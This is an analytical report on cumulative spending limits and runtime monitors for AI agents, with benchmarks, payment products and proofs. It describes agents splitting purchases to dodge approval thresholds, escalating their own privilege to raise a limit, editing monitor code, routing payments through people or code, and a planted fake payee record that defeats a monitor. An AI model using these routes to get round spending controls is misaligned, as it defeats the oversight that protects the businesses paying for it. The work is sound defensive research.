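The amount of a payment is known before it is made, but the cost of a call to an AI model is not. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word, and the number of tokens depends on how much the model writes. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, point out that if a system receives the cost only after a call, it can stop the next call but not the one that exceeds the limit. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the system stopped it.

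If each call costs at most *m* and the system allows a call whenever the total is below the limit *C*, spending can approach *C* + *m*. The EU's value counter for contactless cards has a similar effect, because it doesn't include the current payment. With *k* calls running at once, spending can approach *C* + *k* × *m*. For example, if ten agents share a $10 limit and each starts a call of up to $0.50 when the total is $9.99, the total can reach $14.99.

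The system can avoid this by reserving the maximum cost of each call and returning the unused part afterwards. If it reserves $0.50 for a call that costs $0.08, it returns $0.42. The limit then holds as long as no call can cost more than its reserved maximum, but some of the budget will go unused. Once the agents have spent $9.60, none of them can start another call, even though most calls would fit within the remaining $0.40.

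*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a software library that uses a related method, capping the length of the model's next response at the number of tokens left in the budget. A long prompt could still take the total over the budget if prompt tokens also count toward it. The library doesn't include model prices, so the application has to calculate any charges in dollars.

Overshooting a limit by one call is often tolerable. Ye and Tan cite a case in which two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. Almost any limit that blocked further calls once it was crossed would have prevented most of that loss. Zhang and colleagues, who study attacks that make a victim's AI agents run up large bills, tested a $0.10 limit on specially constructed sequences of calls. Spending reached at most $0.105, including the call that crossed the limit.

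A limit can also stop useful work. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues gave agents 24 legitimate tasks. With a fixed $0.10 budget, the agents completed 13. When the budget could rise to $0.13 and then $0.16, but only after the system had verified progress, they completed 22, and the average cost rose from $0.099 to $0.113. This approach is promising because an agent cannot unlock more money simply by claiming progress. However, the test covered one model, and somebody has to define progress for each kind of task.

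Ye and Tan's results are harder to interpret. They gave agents 70 coding problems, with and without limits. With limits, average use fell 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and the share of problems solved fell from 60% to 53%. The drop in success was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The token limit was 50,000, well above the average use even without limits, so two other differences probably caused much of the saving. The limited agents had three rounds of revision instead of six, and their instructions included the remaining budget.

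### Allowances for sub-agents

AI agents can create sub-agents and give them part of a task. If each sub-agent receives a copy of its parent's limit, the total they can spend grows with every sub-agent. If an agent with a $100 limit creates five sub-agents, the six agents can spend $600 in total. If every agent creates three sub-agents, down through five levels, the original agent and its 363 descendants can spend $36,400.

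The remedy is to subtract each sub-agent's allowance from its parent's budget. If an agent with $100 gives $15 to each of five sub-agents, it keeps $25, and the total is still $100 however many levels follow. Ye and Tan require the sub-agents' budgets to add up to no more than the parent's. AESP reserves a sub-agent's limits out of its parent's remaining budget and also charges the parent for whatever the sub-agent spends. Each charge has to replace part of the reservation, or the same dollar would count twice.

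Dividing a limit this way also removes much of the risk of stale authorizations. If the 20 purchasing agents each receive $1,000 of the team's $20,000, the system can check each agent's spending against its own allowance without reading a shared total. But an agent that needs $1,500 has to stop even if another has spent nothing.

Ye and Tan return unused money to a shared pool when a sub-agent finishes. That is safe only if the sub-agent has no payments or model calls still in progress, since otherwise two agents could spend the same money.

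Their trials also show that dividing a budget correctly does not guarantee that agents stay within it. In 50 trials, Ye and Tan report that the agents' allowances never added up to more than the total budget of 100,000 tokens. But in one of those trials, the agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000. Ye and Tan suggest keeping 10% to 15% of a budget in reserve, which would be 10,000 to 15,000 tokens here, less than the 16,000 by which that agent exceeded its allowance.

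Concordat also subtracts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's, but version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts. A parent with 50,000 tokens that gave a sub-agent −20,000 would have been left with 50,000 − (−20,000) = 70,000. The same version let agents continue after they had used up a dollar budget. Sikaroudi corrected both errors in version 0.0.4, which accepts only finite amounts of zero or more. A sub-agent also cannot have an unlimited budget for anything its parent has a limit on.

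The subtraction rule was right, but the software accepted numbers it should have rejected. Tests that used only ordinary allowances would have missed the error. Sikaroudi's published experiments would have missed it too, because they measured whether customer-service agents obtained a clear "yes" before changing a booking. Concordat's agents never made a change without one, by the experiment's definition, but that result does not show whether Concordat's budgets work. A developer who relies on those budgets should test negative, zero and very large allowances, and several sub-agents asking for money at once.

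## AI agents whose small actions add up

Reservations and sub-agent allowances protect a running total, but many controls on AI agents don't keep one. They check each payment or other action separately, so a series of small approved actions can add up to something nobody approved.

Suppose a company lets AI agents buy office supplies without approval as long as each purchase costs less than $100, and its policy is to spend at most $250 a day. Even if every purchase is under $100, the company can exceed its daily limit in three ways.

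| Route | What happens |
|---|---|
| Accumulation | One agent buys three things the office needs, for $90 each |
| Splitting | One agent can't buy a $270 set of shelves without approval, so it buys the set in three $90 parts |
| Several agents | Three agents each buy a $90 item, and none knows about the others |

The company spends $270 in each case, so a cumulative limit of $250 a day for the whole company would stop the last purchase, whatever the agents were trying to do. But the faults differ. With accumulation, the company wrote a policy but never built a check for it. With splitting, the agent is treating the approval rule as an obstacle, and lowering the $100 threshold might only lead to smaller parts. With several agents, a check may exist but use the wrong aggregation key, since a limit of $250 per agent would allow all three purchases.

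### Compositional policy violations

In *Compositional Policy Violations* (September 18, 2026), Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues use "compositional policy violation" for a process in which every step passes its own check but the process as a whole breaks its policy. The paper is conceptual, with no experiment and no estimate of how often such violations happen. Three of the four authors list addresses at RunCtrl, a company in this field, so they have a commercial reason to stress the problem.

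The paper's example of a "cumulative sum violation" is a single agent making three $90 purchases. Each is within the $100 purchase limit, but the $270 total exceeds the $250 daily limit by $20. The paper's fix is to add a running total at the level the policy covers, which here is a day's spending.

Kurady and colleagues' other main example comes from insurance. An insurer's policy is to refer any account with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years to a manager before quoting a price. Software reads the first document, finds $210,000 of losses and correctly sends the account for an automatic quote. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, bringing the total to $285,000, but the check has already run, so the insurer issues a quote without a manager seeing the account. They call this "threshold laundering", although nobody intended it.

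The insurer can fix this by repeating its existing check on the final figure just before it commits itself. A new running total would not help, because the file already contains the correct figure of $285,000. The automatic quote is much like a stale authorization (Keeping the running total correct), although here the documents arrived in sequence and no two requests collided.

Kurady and colleagues argue that running the check last works for one figure but not for several that become final at different times, such as losses after intake and premiums after rating. That is right if each check can run only once. In practice, the insurer could repeat every check just before issuing the quote, which is what their repair amounts to.

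Two other types of violation involve information that changes between steps. In an example of "authority creep", an account with three or more material exceptions to the insurer's guidelines must go to a senior person. Software finds four, but later steps settle one as an address mismatch, remove one as a duplicate and judge one immaterial, so the routing step counts only one. The repair is to trace the count back to the original evidence. In "context collapse", each step summarises the last one accurately, but by the end the reviewer sees only one of the five facts that mattered. The repair is to decide again from the original submission.

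Authority creep could also weaken a spending limit. If one program is allowed to label purchases as exempt and another adds up only the rest, the total can be far below actual spending even when the addition is correct. The program that enforces the limit should therefore start from the payment records.

Kurady and colleagues argue that step-by-step checks cannot detect these violations, however accurate they are. This is true almost by definition if a check has no memory, but one that remembers the day's earlier purchases can stop the third one. The researchers accept that monitoring a whole process is not a new technique.

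They also cite the US structuring law as a precedent for rules about a series of transactions. That law is a poor match because structuring requires intent, unlike the violations they study. The rule that adds up a customer's cash transactions over one day is a closer match.

### What a detector would miss

The proposed detector would record everything that happens in a process, rebuild the relevant totals from the original records and compare them with the policy. Kurady and colleagues list several ways in which it could fail:

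- An earlier step may have deleted evidence that the detector needs.
- Events may arrive late or out of order, and some outside tools keep no usable log.
- The agent's memory or unrecorded reasoning may contain something relevant.
- The software may misread documents, for example by counting one loss twice under two claim numbers.
- Some rules need judgment, such as whether an exception is "material". If the detector relies on an AI model similar to the one it is checking, both may make the same mistake.
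- The records may not show which accounts belong to the same person or company.
- Storing and rechecking everything costs money. Deciding a case again from the original documents can cost almost as much as handling it by hand.

Weak entity resolution, which leaves one person's accounts unlinked, is the most serious of these problems for spending limits. Payment records usually show amounts and dates clearly. But if an agent makes its three $90 purchases through three unlinked accounts, even a perfect log shows three totals of $90 instead of one total of $270. More detailed records of each purchase do not help unless they also show that the accounts belong to the same person.

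The detector's timing also matters, because if it examines the log after the third purchase, it can only report that the company has overspent by $20.

### The Agent Money Benchmark

Agents can also lose money by paying more than once for the same thing. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) tested this in *Agent Money Benchmark* by giving 12 AI models 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, for a total of 960 runs. The agents bought data with real money in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, using x402, a way to pay for individual web requests. Each task came with a budget and required an expense report. The researchers compared the payments with the sellers' quotes, the data delivered and the agents' reports.

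Some sellers asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, and the agents did so in 52 of 108 cases (48%). Five of the 12 models never paid twice, including Claude Opus 5.5, which refused all nine requests it received. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine of its requests. If the other models also received about nine requests each, the seven that ever paid twice did so about 83% of the time (52 of 63).

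The models also differed widely on the payment tasks overall. The table shows six of the models. The 26 adversarial tasks are those in which the main challenge was a dishonest seller.

| Model | Payment tasks passed | Tasks with a payment or budget error | Adversarial tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.8% | 0% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.5% | 0% | 96.2% |
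| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.5% | 15.0% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.3% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45.0% | 32.5% | 7.7% |

The sums were tiny. The two examples that Chen and colleagues describe in detail had budgets of $0.024 and $0.060, and one of the repeat charges was $0.001. At that price, all 52 repeat payments would have cost about five cents. The benchmark can't show whether an agent would be more careful with $100. Each model also attempted each task only once.

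Chen and colleagues estimate that the models wasted between $21.00 and $70.80 of every $100, but most of this is not money lost to sellers. The estimate counts part of the cost of running a model as waste when its research answer is incomplete. Of the $21.00 for Claude Fable 5.2, $19.60 came from imperfect research answers. A single duplicate charge of $0.001 can also cause the whole cost of a run to be counted as waste.

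All three authors work at BlockRun, which developed the benchmark and operates the service through which the models ran. BlockRun therefore has an interest in companies letting agents spend money, and perhaps in convincing them to compare models first. The large differences between models are still informative, because the researchers graded the payment tasks against actual payments using fixed rules.

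### Why a budget caps these losses without preventing them

In one of the benchmark's tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had each made the same 12 purchases, for $0.012 in total, when a seller asked them to pay again for a filing. Opus refused and bought the filing from another seller for $0.010. Sonnet paid the original seller another $0.001.

| | Total spent | Budget left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
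| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.022 | $0.002 | Passed |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.013 | $0.011 | Failed for paying twice |

Judged on budget alone, Sonnet did better, saving the client $0.009, so the benchmark's verdict is a little harsh in this case. Still, any seller who notices that an agent accepts repeat charges can easily exploit it. Sonnet also passed all 27 tasks designed mainly to test working within a budget, which shows that keeping to a budget and refusing unjustified charges are different skills.

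A budget limits an agent's total spending, but it doesn't stop payments that aren't owed if the total stays under the limit. Suppose an agent with a budget of $250 a day has to buy ten items a day at $20 each. If it pays twice for one item every day, it spends $220 a day, so the budget never blocks a payment, and the company loses $5,000 over 250 working days. If it pays twice for every item, it has spent $240 after six items and can't buy the other four, so the company discovers the problem.

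In general, an agent can waste the difference between its budget and what it needs without anyone noticing. Here, that difference is $50 a day. The company can lose at most $250 a day, even if the agent malfunctions completely. A smaller budget reduces both figures but can block legitimate purchases, as the $100 budget did in the tests by Uddin and colleagues.

Preventing duplicate payments requires a different check, which compares each new charge with past receipts. Srivastava and Paul (2026) provide some evidence in *Agentic Commerce Bench* that this works, though they tested a fraud detector developed by their employer, Gordon AI. The benchmark's payment records are computer-generated, based partly on real data. In these records, 20.3% of payments fail to settle, agents retry 70% of the failures, and 65% of the retries cause a double payment. This produces about 92 double payments for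 every 1,000 payments, with no dishonest seller involved.

One detector flagged 410 of 411 sessions in which an agent accidentally paid twice. It relies on each intended purchase having its own identifier, which the agent reuses if it retries. Without one, paying twice for a report looks the same as buying two copies. Companies that let agents spend money should probably add this identifier before putting much time into fine-tuning budgets.

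A seller who charges slightly too much is harder to detect. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing each quote with the listed price. Srivastava and Paul found that honest sellers also change their prices, so their detector caught only 3% of overcharges. Catching more would have meant refusing about a fifth of legitimate purchases. A budget may be the main protection against small overcharges.

People can't check every payment either. The typical payment in Srivastava and Paul's data was $0.007, and they estimate that one human review costs about $1, or 143 times as much. A $250 budget would cover about 35,700 such payments, and reviewing them all would cost about $35,700, so a person can only check totals, a small sample or the payments that software flags.

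### Splitting to get past a refusal

An agent that can't buy the $270 shelves without approval can ask for approval, give up, or buy them in parts. Software designed to finish tasks could easily make the mistake of buying in parts without intending to deceive anyone.

A short search of recent research found no published test in which agents split a task to avoid approval without being told to. The closest test, in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), evaluates a system that blocks split transfers (What a proven cumulative limit guarantees), but its prompt explicitly guides the agent to break a large transfer into small ones. In another scenario, an agent must pay 600 yuan with a daily limit of 500, but the instructions say that splitting the payment would not complete the task. Neither test shows what an agent would do if left to choose.

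Researchers could run a simple test of whether approval thresholds lead agents to split purchases. They could ask agents to buy a set of shelves, sold whole for $270 or as three $90 parts, and give them a working way to request approval. Half the agents would need approval for purchases of $100 or more, and the other half would not. If the agents with the threshold bought the parts much more often, the threshold would be the likely reason. Researchers could also vary how long approval takes, because an agent may be more likely to split a purchase if it would have to wait until Monday for approval.

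Reading an agent's stated reasoning might catch some splitting. Srivastava and Paul gave two programs a sentence announcing a plan to split a payment into three to stay under a limit. A widely used security scanner scored the sentence 0, because the scanner looks for attempts to break an AI model's safety rules. An AI model acting as a judge scored it 0.95 out of 1. But on the benchmark, this judge caught only 53% of sessions in which the agent planned to evade a rule, and it wrongly flagged 13.3% of honest sessions. It also can't catch an agent that never states its plan.

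Payment patterns are another clue. Their detector flagged 53% of sessions with payments split to stay within a limit, and 6.5% of honest sessions. If one session in 100 involved splitting, only about one flagged session in 13 would be a real case. The 53% comes from only 30 sessions, so it could be off by about 19 percentage points. The detector flagged only 11% of sessions with an unusually rapid series of payments, and none of those in which the agent spread payments among different recipients.

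These results favour a cumulative limit, which can be applied without recognising a pattern or establishing a purpose. It also catches payments to new recipients if the total covers them all. The European purchasing rule, based on the effect of dividing a contract, is a better model for agents than a rule based on the buyer's reason for dividing it.

People can also deliberately divide a harmful request into parts that each pass a safety check, and limits on money do nothing about that.

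### Several agents, each within its limit

Zhang and colleagues say in their survey of blockchain payments between agents that a series of valid payments can exceed the intended spending through repetition, "fragmentation" or timing. Cooperating agents can also spread payments across their identities while each obeys its own rules. They add that reputation scores and deposits may give warning of this but do not prevent it.

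The survey reviews existing designs and does not measure how often this happens. It also overstates its case by claiming that current authorization rules don't capture cumulative spending, since its own classification of those rules includes a category with spending totals and rate limits. A fairer conclusion is that such rules exist, but many systems either don't use them or apply them to one agent at a time.

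Zhang and colleagues want future systems to take into account how much an agent has spent, how often and with whom, and to tighten its permissions when its behaviour changes. This could catch an agent that suddenly starts making many small payments. It would be less useful against 20 agents that have always made a few small payments each, unless the system also added up the payments of all 20.

Passing authority from one agent to another can create the same problem. *AIP* (2026) proposes signed tokens that one agent can give another, each with a spending ceiling. If agent A gives agent B a token for 50 cents, the system that checks the token does not add up what B has already spent. B could make ten purchases of 40 cents, $4 in total, and each would pass the token check. The token's record can include the actual costs for a later audit, but the software running the agents has to enforce the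 total. Sikaroudi's method of subtracting each allowance from the parent's budget is one way to do that.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, describes version 0.2, released in April. A user can sign an open mandate, a standing permission with conditions, and then leave the agent to shop. The agent signs a closed mandate for each purchase. One open mandate may cover several purchases only if its terms allow reuse and the purchases together stay within every cumulative limit.

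Somebody has to keep a running total of what an agent spends under one permission. A shop can't do this because it sees only its own sales. The credential provider, which checks the payment mandate and issues a payment credential, is better placed to do it, as long as the user has only one provider. Aviv and colleagues could not find a complete public deployment to test and built their own, so how well the totals work in practice is still unknown.

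### Limits in current payment products

Stripe, Circle, Coinbase and Amazon Web Services (AWS) offer spending limits for AI agents. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes payment cards for agents, and *Agentic Wallets*, from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, describes wallets for them. Circle, the company behind USDC, also offers agent wallets. AWS's *SessionLimits* describes the spending limit in its AgentCore Payments service.

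| Product | Limits | Aggregation key | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | Per payment and per period | A card, or a cardholder across all their cards | Periods such as a day, week or month |
| Circle | Per transaction and per period | A wallet, on one blockchain or all supported ones | Day, week and month |
| Coinbase | Per payment and per session | A session | The session |
| AWS | Total per session | A session belonging to one user | Until the session expires |

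The user sets the Coinbase limits, and the agent can't change them. Circle emails the user a code to confirm any change. TechInformed's *AWS lets AI agents pay through Stripe and Coinbase* reports that AWS says it enforces its limits in the infrastructure. This is useful because a dishonest seller who persuades the agent to ignore its instructions still can't raise the limit.

A session limit restricts an agent's total spending only if starting new sessions is also controlled. An example in the AWS documentation allows $100 in a session that expires after 60 minutes. A program that started a new session every hour could spend $2,400 a day, and more if sessions overlapped. An optional setting in one of AWS's tools creates or reuses a session automatically, so it is important to know which it does.

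Session records may also be incomplete. In the real payment data behind Srivastava and Paul's benchmark, the agent is recorded for all 1,068 settled payments, but the session is recorded for only about five. Most of these payments came from one agent, so the figures may not be typical. Still, a company that uses session limits should also add up spending by agent or user over a longer period.

On Stripe, a limit on the cardholder is a better choice than a limit on each card when a business gives an agent single-use cards, which become invalid after one purchase or task. Stripe carries a card's limit over to its replacement, but a series of new cards would apparently each have their own limit. A cardholder limit covers all of that person's or company's cards. It could also serve as a team limit if the company issues one card per agent under a single cardholder.

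Some businesses can let an agent create cards and cardholders through Stripe's tools, which would give the agent new aggregation keys. If each new card had the default limit of $500 a day, an agent that created ten could spend $5,000 a day. Businesses that use this feature should not let an agent that spends money also create cards.

Stripe also warns that its spending totals can be up to 30 seconds out of date. Agents can easily make several purchases in that time, which people rarely do. If ten agents each spent $100 on the same cardholder's cards within 30 seconds, Stripe might approve all ten payments despite a $500 limit. A business can protect itself by approving payments with its own software, which would need to reserve the money for each payment as it approved it. The software has two seconds to respond before Stripe applies the card's default rules. Tips and fees added later can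 also push spending above the limit.

Circle's default limit is 100 USDC a month, which is sensibly low for someone who forgets to set their own. It seems to apply to each blockchain separately, so an agent using five blockchains might be able to spend 500 USDC a month. A global limit prevents this. If a wallet has both a global limit and one for a single blockchain, the stricter one applies.

An approval lets another program take money from the wallet. To be safe, Circle counts the full approved amount against the limit as soon as the agent submits the approval, so approving 100 USDC for a 5 USDC purchase uses up 100 USDC of the limit. However, Circle checks only requests that go through its own service, so a program that the wallet had already approved could still take money without any check. Anyone who sets a limit on an existing wallet should therefore cancel its old approvals first.

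## What a proven cumulative limit guarantees

Circle's spending limit covers only requests that pass through Circle's own service, so a proof that the limit works would cover only those requests. For those requests, a cumulative limit is one of the few controls on an AI agent that anyone can prove correct. The proof takes a few lines and requires no knowledge of what the agent wants or how it reasons. Whether the limit also prevents serious harm depends on further assumptions, and the most doubtful is that small harms add up the way small payments do.

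### Why a monitor can enforce a total

Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and stops the program before a step that would break a rule. Such a monitor has a record of the past steps and the proposed next one. It has no information about what the program will do later, or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, showed that a rule must then meet three conditions:

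1. Each run of the program obeys or breaks the rule by itself, whatever happens in other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing later can repair it.
3. Any run that breaks the rule does so at a definite step.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, and a limit of $250 a day is one. If an agent has already spent $180 that day, a monitor can refuse another purchase of $90 from the record alone, whatever the agent's reason for it, because later purchases could only raise the total. Basin et al. (2012) also class history-based access control, which decides what a user may do based on what the user has already done, as a safety property.

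Some rules that look similar fail the test. Suppose the company wants the average purchase to cost at most $50. An agent that buys something for $90 can still comply by buying something for $10 next. A monitor that can't predict later purchases has to block the $90 purchase, so it enforces a stricter rule than the company asked for. *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a set of slides, lists a required average running time among the rules that monitors cannot enforce. It also lists a rule that every request gets a response, which fails because a response could always come later.

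The proof that a monitor can enforce a cumulative limit uses induction. Let *C* be the limit and *S* the total charged so far, which starts at zero. No charge is negative. The monitor takes requests one at a time and approves a request with charge *c* only if *S* + *c* ≤ *C*.

- At the start, *S* = 0, which is within the limit.
- Suppose *S* ≤ *C* before some request. If the monitor refuses it, *S* stays the same. If the monitor approves it, the new total is *S* + *c*, which is at most *C* because that was the condition for approval.

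The total is therefore within the limit after every request, however many there are. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's motives, so it holds equally for a careful agent, a confused one and one that an attacker controls. It requires requests to be handled one at a time, because the monitor could otherwise check simultaneous requests against the same outdated total (see "Keeping the running total correct").

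The proof does not show that the agent can still do its job, since a monitor that refused everything would also stay within the limit. Schneider notes that forbidding more never breaks a safety property. He also shows that several monitors running together enforce all their rules, so a company can add a team limit to its limits for each agent without weakening either.

Schneider's monitors stop the program, whereas a payment system usually refuses one payment and lets the agent continue. He saw little difference between stopping the program and replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) describes later research on monitors that can suppress or insert actions. Monitors that do both can enforce some rules that are not safety properties, but enforcing a spending limit only requires the ability to refuse payments.

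### Testing a limit of 500

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, from May 2026, applies this kind of proof to AI agents. The agent must express each action as a short structured command, such as a transfer of 350. A program called a solver then checks whether the command is logically consistent with the current totals and some fixed rules. If it isn't, the action does not go ahead.

In the payment test, the system tracks the total sent (initially 0), the daily limit (500 units) and the agent's privilege level (1). Two invariants, or conditions that must hold after every step, apply:

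- The total sent is no more than the limit.
- If the limit is anything other than 500, the agent's privilege level is at least 10.

In one published run, the agent transferred 350 and then tried to transfer another 250. The total would have been 600, so the solver blocked the second transfer.

The researchers wrote 90 scenarios. The agent tried to split a payment in 30, tried to change the rules or its own privileges in another 30, and made an honest payment in the other 30. They compared the solver with a stateless check, which looks at each action alone, and with an AI model as judge. The table shows results for the five models that produced valid runs. The paper calls the figures accuracy, but its other statistics imply they are the share of the 60 attacks that each method blocked.

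| Model acting as the agent | Stateless check | Model judge | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 53.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.0% | 43.3% | 100% |

The stateless check probably scored 50% so often because it missed one of the two kinds of attack entirely. The paper doesn't explain the exception, Gemini 3 Flash. That result would occur if the model kept requesting more than 500 in one payment, which even a stateless check blocks. The judge wrongly blocked two of the 30 honest payments in the GPT-5.4 runs, and the other methods blocked none.

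The solver's perfect score adds little to the proof, since any correct implementation would score perfectly. The researchers similarly describe the tests as "illustrative realizations of the theoretical framework, rather than as statistically representative benchmarks". They also left out the obvious alternative, a counter that adds up transfers, which would also detect that 350 + 250 is more than 500. The results are good evidence that a check needs a memory, but no evidence that a solver enforces a spending limit better than ordinary addition does.

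### The missing privilege step

The two invariants do not by themselves stop an agent that first raises its own privilege. Suppose the agent could take these three steps:

1. Raise its privilege from 1 to 10. The limit is still 500, so both invariants hold.
2. Change the limit to 600. The privilege level is now 10, so the second invariant allows this.
3. Pay 600, which is within the new limit.

Every step passes the test, yet the agent has paid more than the original limit. This can't happen in the published proof's model, which includes only transfers and changes to the limit, so the privilege level stays fixed. But in one group of attacks, the prompt gives the agent a tool for raising its privilege.

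The two invariants do not cover self-escalation, but the tested system has a separate rule against it. In a published trace, GPT-5.2 asked to raise its privilege from 1 to 2, and the solver rejected the request. The proof could easily be extended to cover this route by adding the third action and the third rule. A proof can also go out of date when an agent gets a new tool, so anyone who adds one has to check whether the proof's model includes it.

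The model for the payment test has two other gaps. It covers only a single day, because no step resets the total at midnight. The argument about split transfers also relies on the total never falling, but the written rules don't require transfers to be positive. A transfer of −400 would lower the recorded total and allow more spending, much like the negative allowances that Sikaroudi had to fix in Concordat.

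### Rules that need more than a total

A running total is a simple kind of memory. Suppose a user asks an agent to refund whoever sent money last week. If the only control is a list of permitted tools, the list has to include sending money, and the agent could send any amount to anyone. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a system that uses an AI model to write a policy for each task from the user's request, before the agent reads anything an attacker might have altered. For the refund, the policy could require the agent to read the transaction list first, and then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount on that list.

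The researchers assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, and checked whether the policy still allowed any sequence of actions that would achieve the attacker's goal. This is a demanding test, because the agent's own resistance to manipulation doesn't count. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of mostly short tasks in areas such as banking and office work, Sapien ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks, compared with 83–87% for a list of permitted tools. The gap was wider on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks: Sapien ruled out 65% of 212 attacks and the list ruled out 32%.

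On each benchmark, more than 80% of the attacks that remained possible depended on questions of meaning, such as whether a file the agent writes contains what the user wanted. Neither a cumulative limit nor a rule about the order of actions can check that.

A Sapien policy could also include a spending limit, since its rules can read every earlier payment in the task. But each policy covers one task, so the total would reset for the next task.

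Rules about past actions also need a log that records those actions. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded agent runs through MonPoly, a program that checks logs against rules about the order and timing of events. Their five general rules required an approval before risky actions such as deleting files or paying money. On AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70% of successful attacks but also 29% of benign runs. None of the 6,899 runs contained an approval, so the rules worked only as a list of risky kinds of action.

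A narrower rule for banking tasks flagged a transfer only if the payee had not appeared in earlier account data. It reduced the share of honest runs flagged from 44% to 24%, but detection of attacks also fell, from 79% to 70%. The researchers then added one line of text, formatted like an account record, that named the attacker as a past payee. This defeated the rule in 94% of the 403 runs it had flagged. They fixed the weakness by trusting a payee only if the name appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. With the fix, the planted line never worked, and the rule caught as many attacks as before. It would still fail against an attacker who controlled the lookup service.

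Kekatos and colleagues also tested a velocity limit of at most two operations per device in any six hours. MonPoly flagged a third operation within six hours and passed the same operations when they were further apart. They had to write these logs themselves because none of the three attack benchmarks they studied records the time of each action. The test shows that a general-purpose monitor can apply a sliding window, but not how well such a rule works in practice.

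### From a limit on charges to a limit on harm

The case for relying on a cumulative limit to prevent high-stakes harm has five premises:

1. Every action that could cause harm passes through the monitor.
2. The monitor has each action's charge before the action happens.
3. The total harm is no more than the sum of the charges.
4. The monitor groups actions correctly, so that all the actions contributing to a harm count towards one total.
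5. The agent cannot change the limit.

The induction proof shows that the sum of the charges never exceeds *C*. If the premises hold, the harm is at most that sum, and so at most *C*. A company that sets *C* below the level of harm it considers high-stakes is then safe from high-stakes harm by this agent, even if the agent is malicious. The reasoning is valid, so only the premises are open to dispute.

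### Actions that avoid the monitor

According to the slides on the history of security, a monitor must get control at every relevant event, block events that would break the policy, and be tamper-proof. The first requirement is hard to meet if an agent can run its own code, because one approved action might then make a hundred payments. Tiffany and colleagues found their method of little use for checking arbitrary code. For the Toolathlon tests, they removed a tool that runs Python and required their policies to restrict the command line.

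The best defence against code that bypasses the monitor is to put the monitor next to whatever it protects. If only the payment service holds the card details, code that goes around the service cannot pay. This works well for money, which few services can move, but less well for information, which an agent with internet access can send in many ways. Tiffany and colleagues accept that an agent under an attacker's control could leak information even through the timing or order of permitted actions.

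An agent could also get a person to act for it. If it emails a colleague asking her to pay an invoice, the monitor detects an email but no payment. Her own spending limits still apply, but the agent's limit no longer bounds the loss. A company could count payments requested by agents towards the agents' total, if staff record where each request came from.

Harm can also come from doing nothing. An agent that forgets to renew a firm's fire insurance takes no action that the monitor could refuse. Schneider points out that a rule against endless waiting becomes a safety property once it sets a maximum wait, because a breach then happens at a definite moment. A monitor could therefore detect a late renewal. But it can't renew the policy by refusing actions, so it would have to alert someone, and the guarantee would depend on that person acting.

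### Costs that are unknown or unlimited

Reserving an action's maximum cost works even when the actual cost is known only afterwards, as long as there is a maximum. A server rented at $2 an hour has no maximum cost, but the company can set one of $48 by having the server shut down after 24 hours.

Contracts are harder to count against a limit. Suppose an agent signs a guarantee that the company will cover another firm's debts. No money leaves the account that day, so a system that counts only payments would record zero, although the company could later lose millions. The system should count the most the company could owe. If the contract sets no maximum, no finite amount is safe to count, and the monitor should send the contract to a person.

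A cumulative limit still bounds total spending when the charges are slightly too low. For example, if tips added later raise each true cost at most 20% above its charge, a limit of $250 still caps spending at $300. In general, if each cost can exceed its charge by at most a fraction *α*, a limit of *C* caps total spending at (1 + *α*) × *C*. A company can allow for this by setting a slightly lower limit.

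### Grouping and resets

The proof applies to each running total separately, so *K* totals together allow *K* times the limit (What counts as one transaction). A company protecting its own money can avoid this problem by putting one limit on everything that leaves its accounts, whichever agent requested it.

The reply is weaker when the victim is someone else. Suppose agents at ten firms each send one message a day to the same person. Every firm's monitor might show reasonable behaviour, but the recipient gets ten messages a day, and only the recipient's email provider could add them up.

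The period over which payments are grouped also matters, because a daily limit still lets someone drain money slowly. A company could reset the total only after a person has reviewed the payments, but the guarantee would then depend on the reviewer, who could approve a bad pattern for months.

### Changing the limit, or the total

The three-step route through privilege, limit and payment is one way an agent can change its own limit. The obvious remedy is to keep the limit on a system the agent can't access and to make one person or team responsible for raising it. An agent that writes the company's software may require extra precautions, since it might edit the monitor's code during an ordinary task.

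People will sometimes raise the limit for good reasons, and an agent can ask them to. Once they raise it, the proof guarantees only that spending never exceeds the highest limit somebody approved. This is still useful, because it leaves a small number of decisions to review instead of thousands of payments. But if a manager approves every request, the agent effectively has no limit.

The premise also needs to cover the running total. If an agent or an attacker can remove $200 of past spending from the record, a $250 limit allows $450 of spending. The planted line in the experiment by Kekatos and colleagues altered the history in this way and left the rule alone. This is another reason to take the running total from payment records, and never from text the agent has read or written.

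### When small harms do not add up

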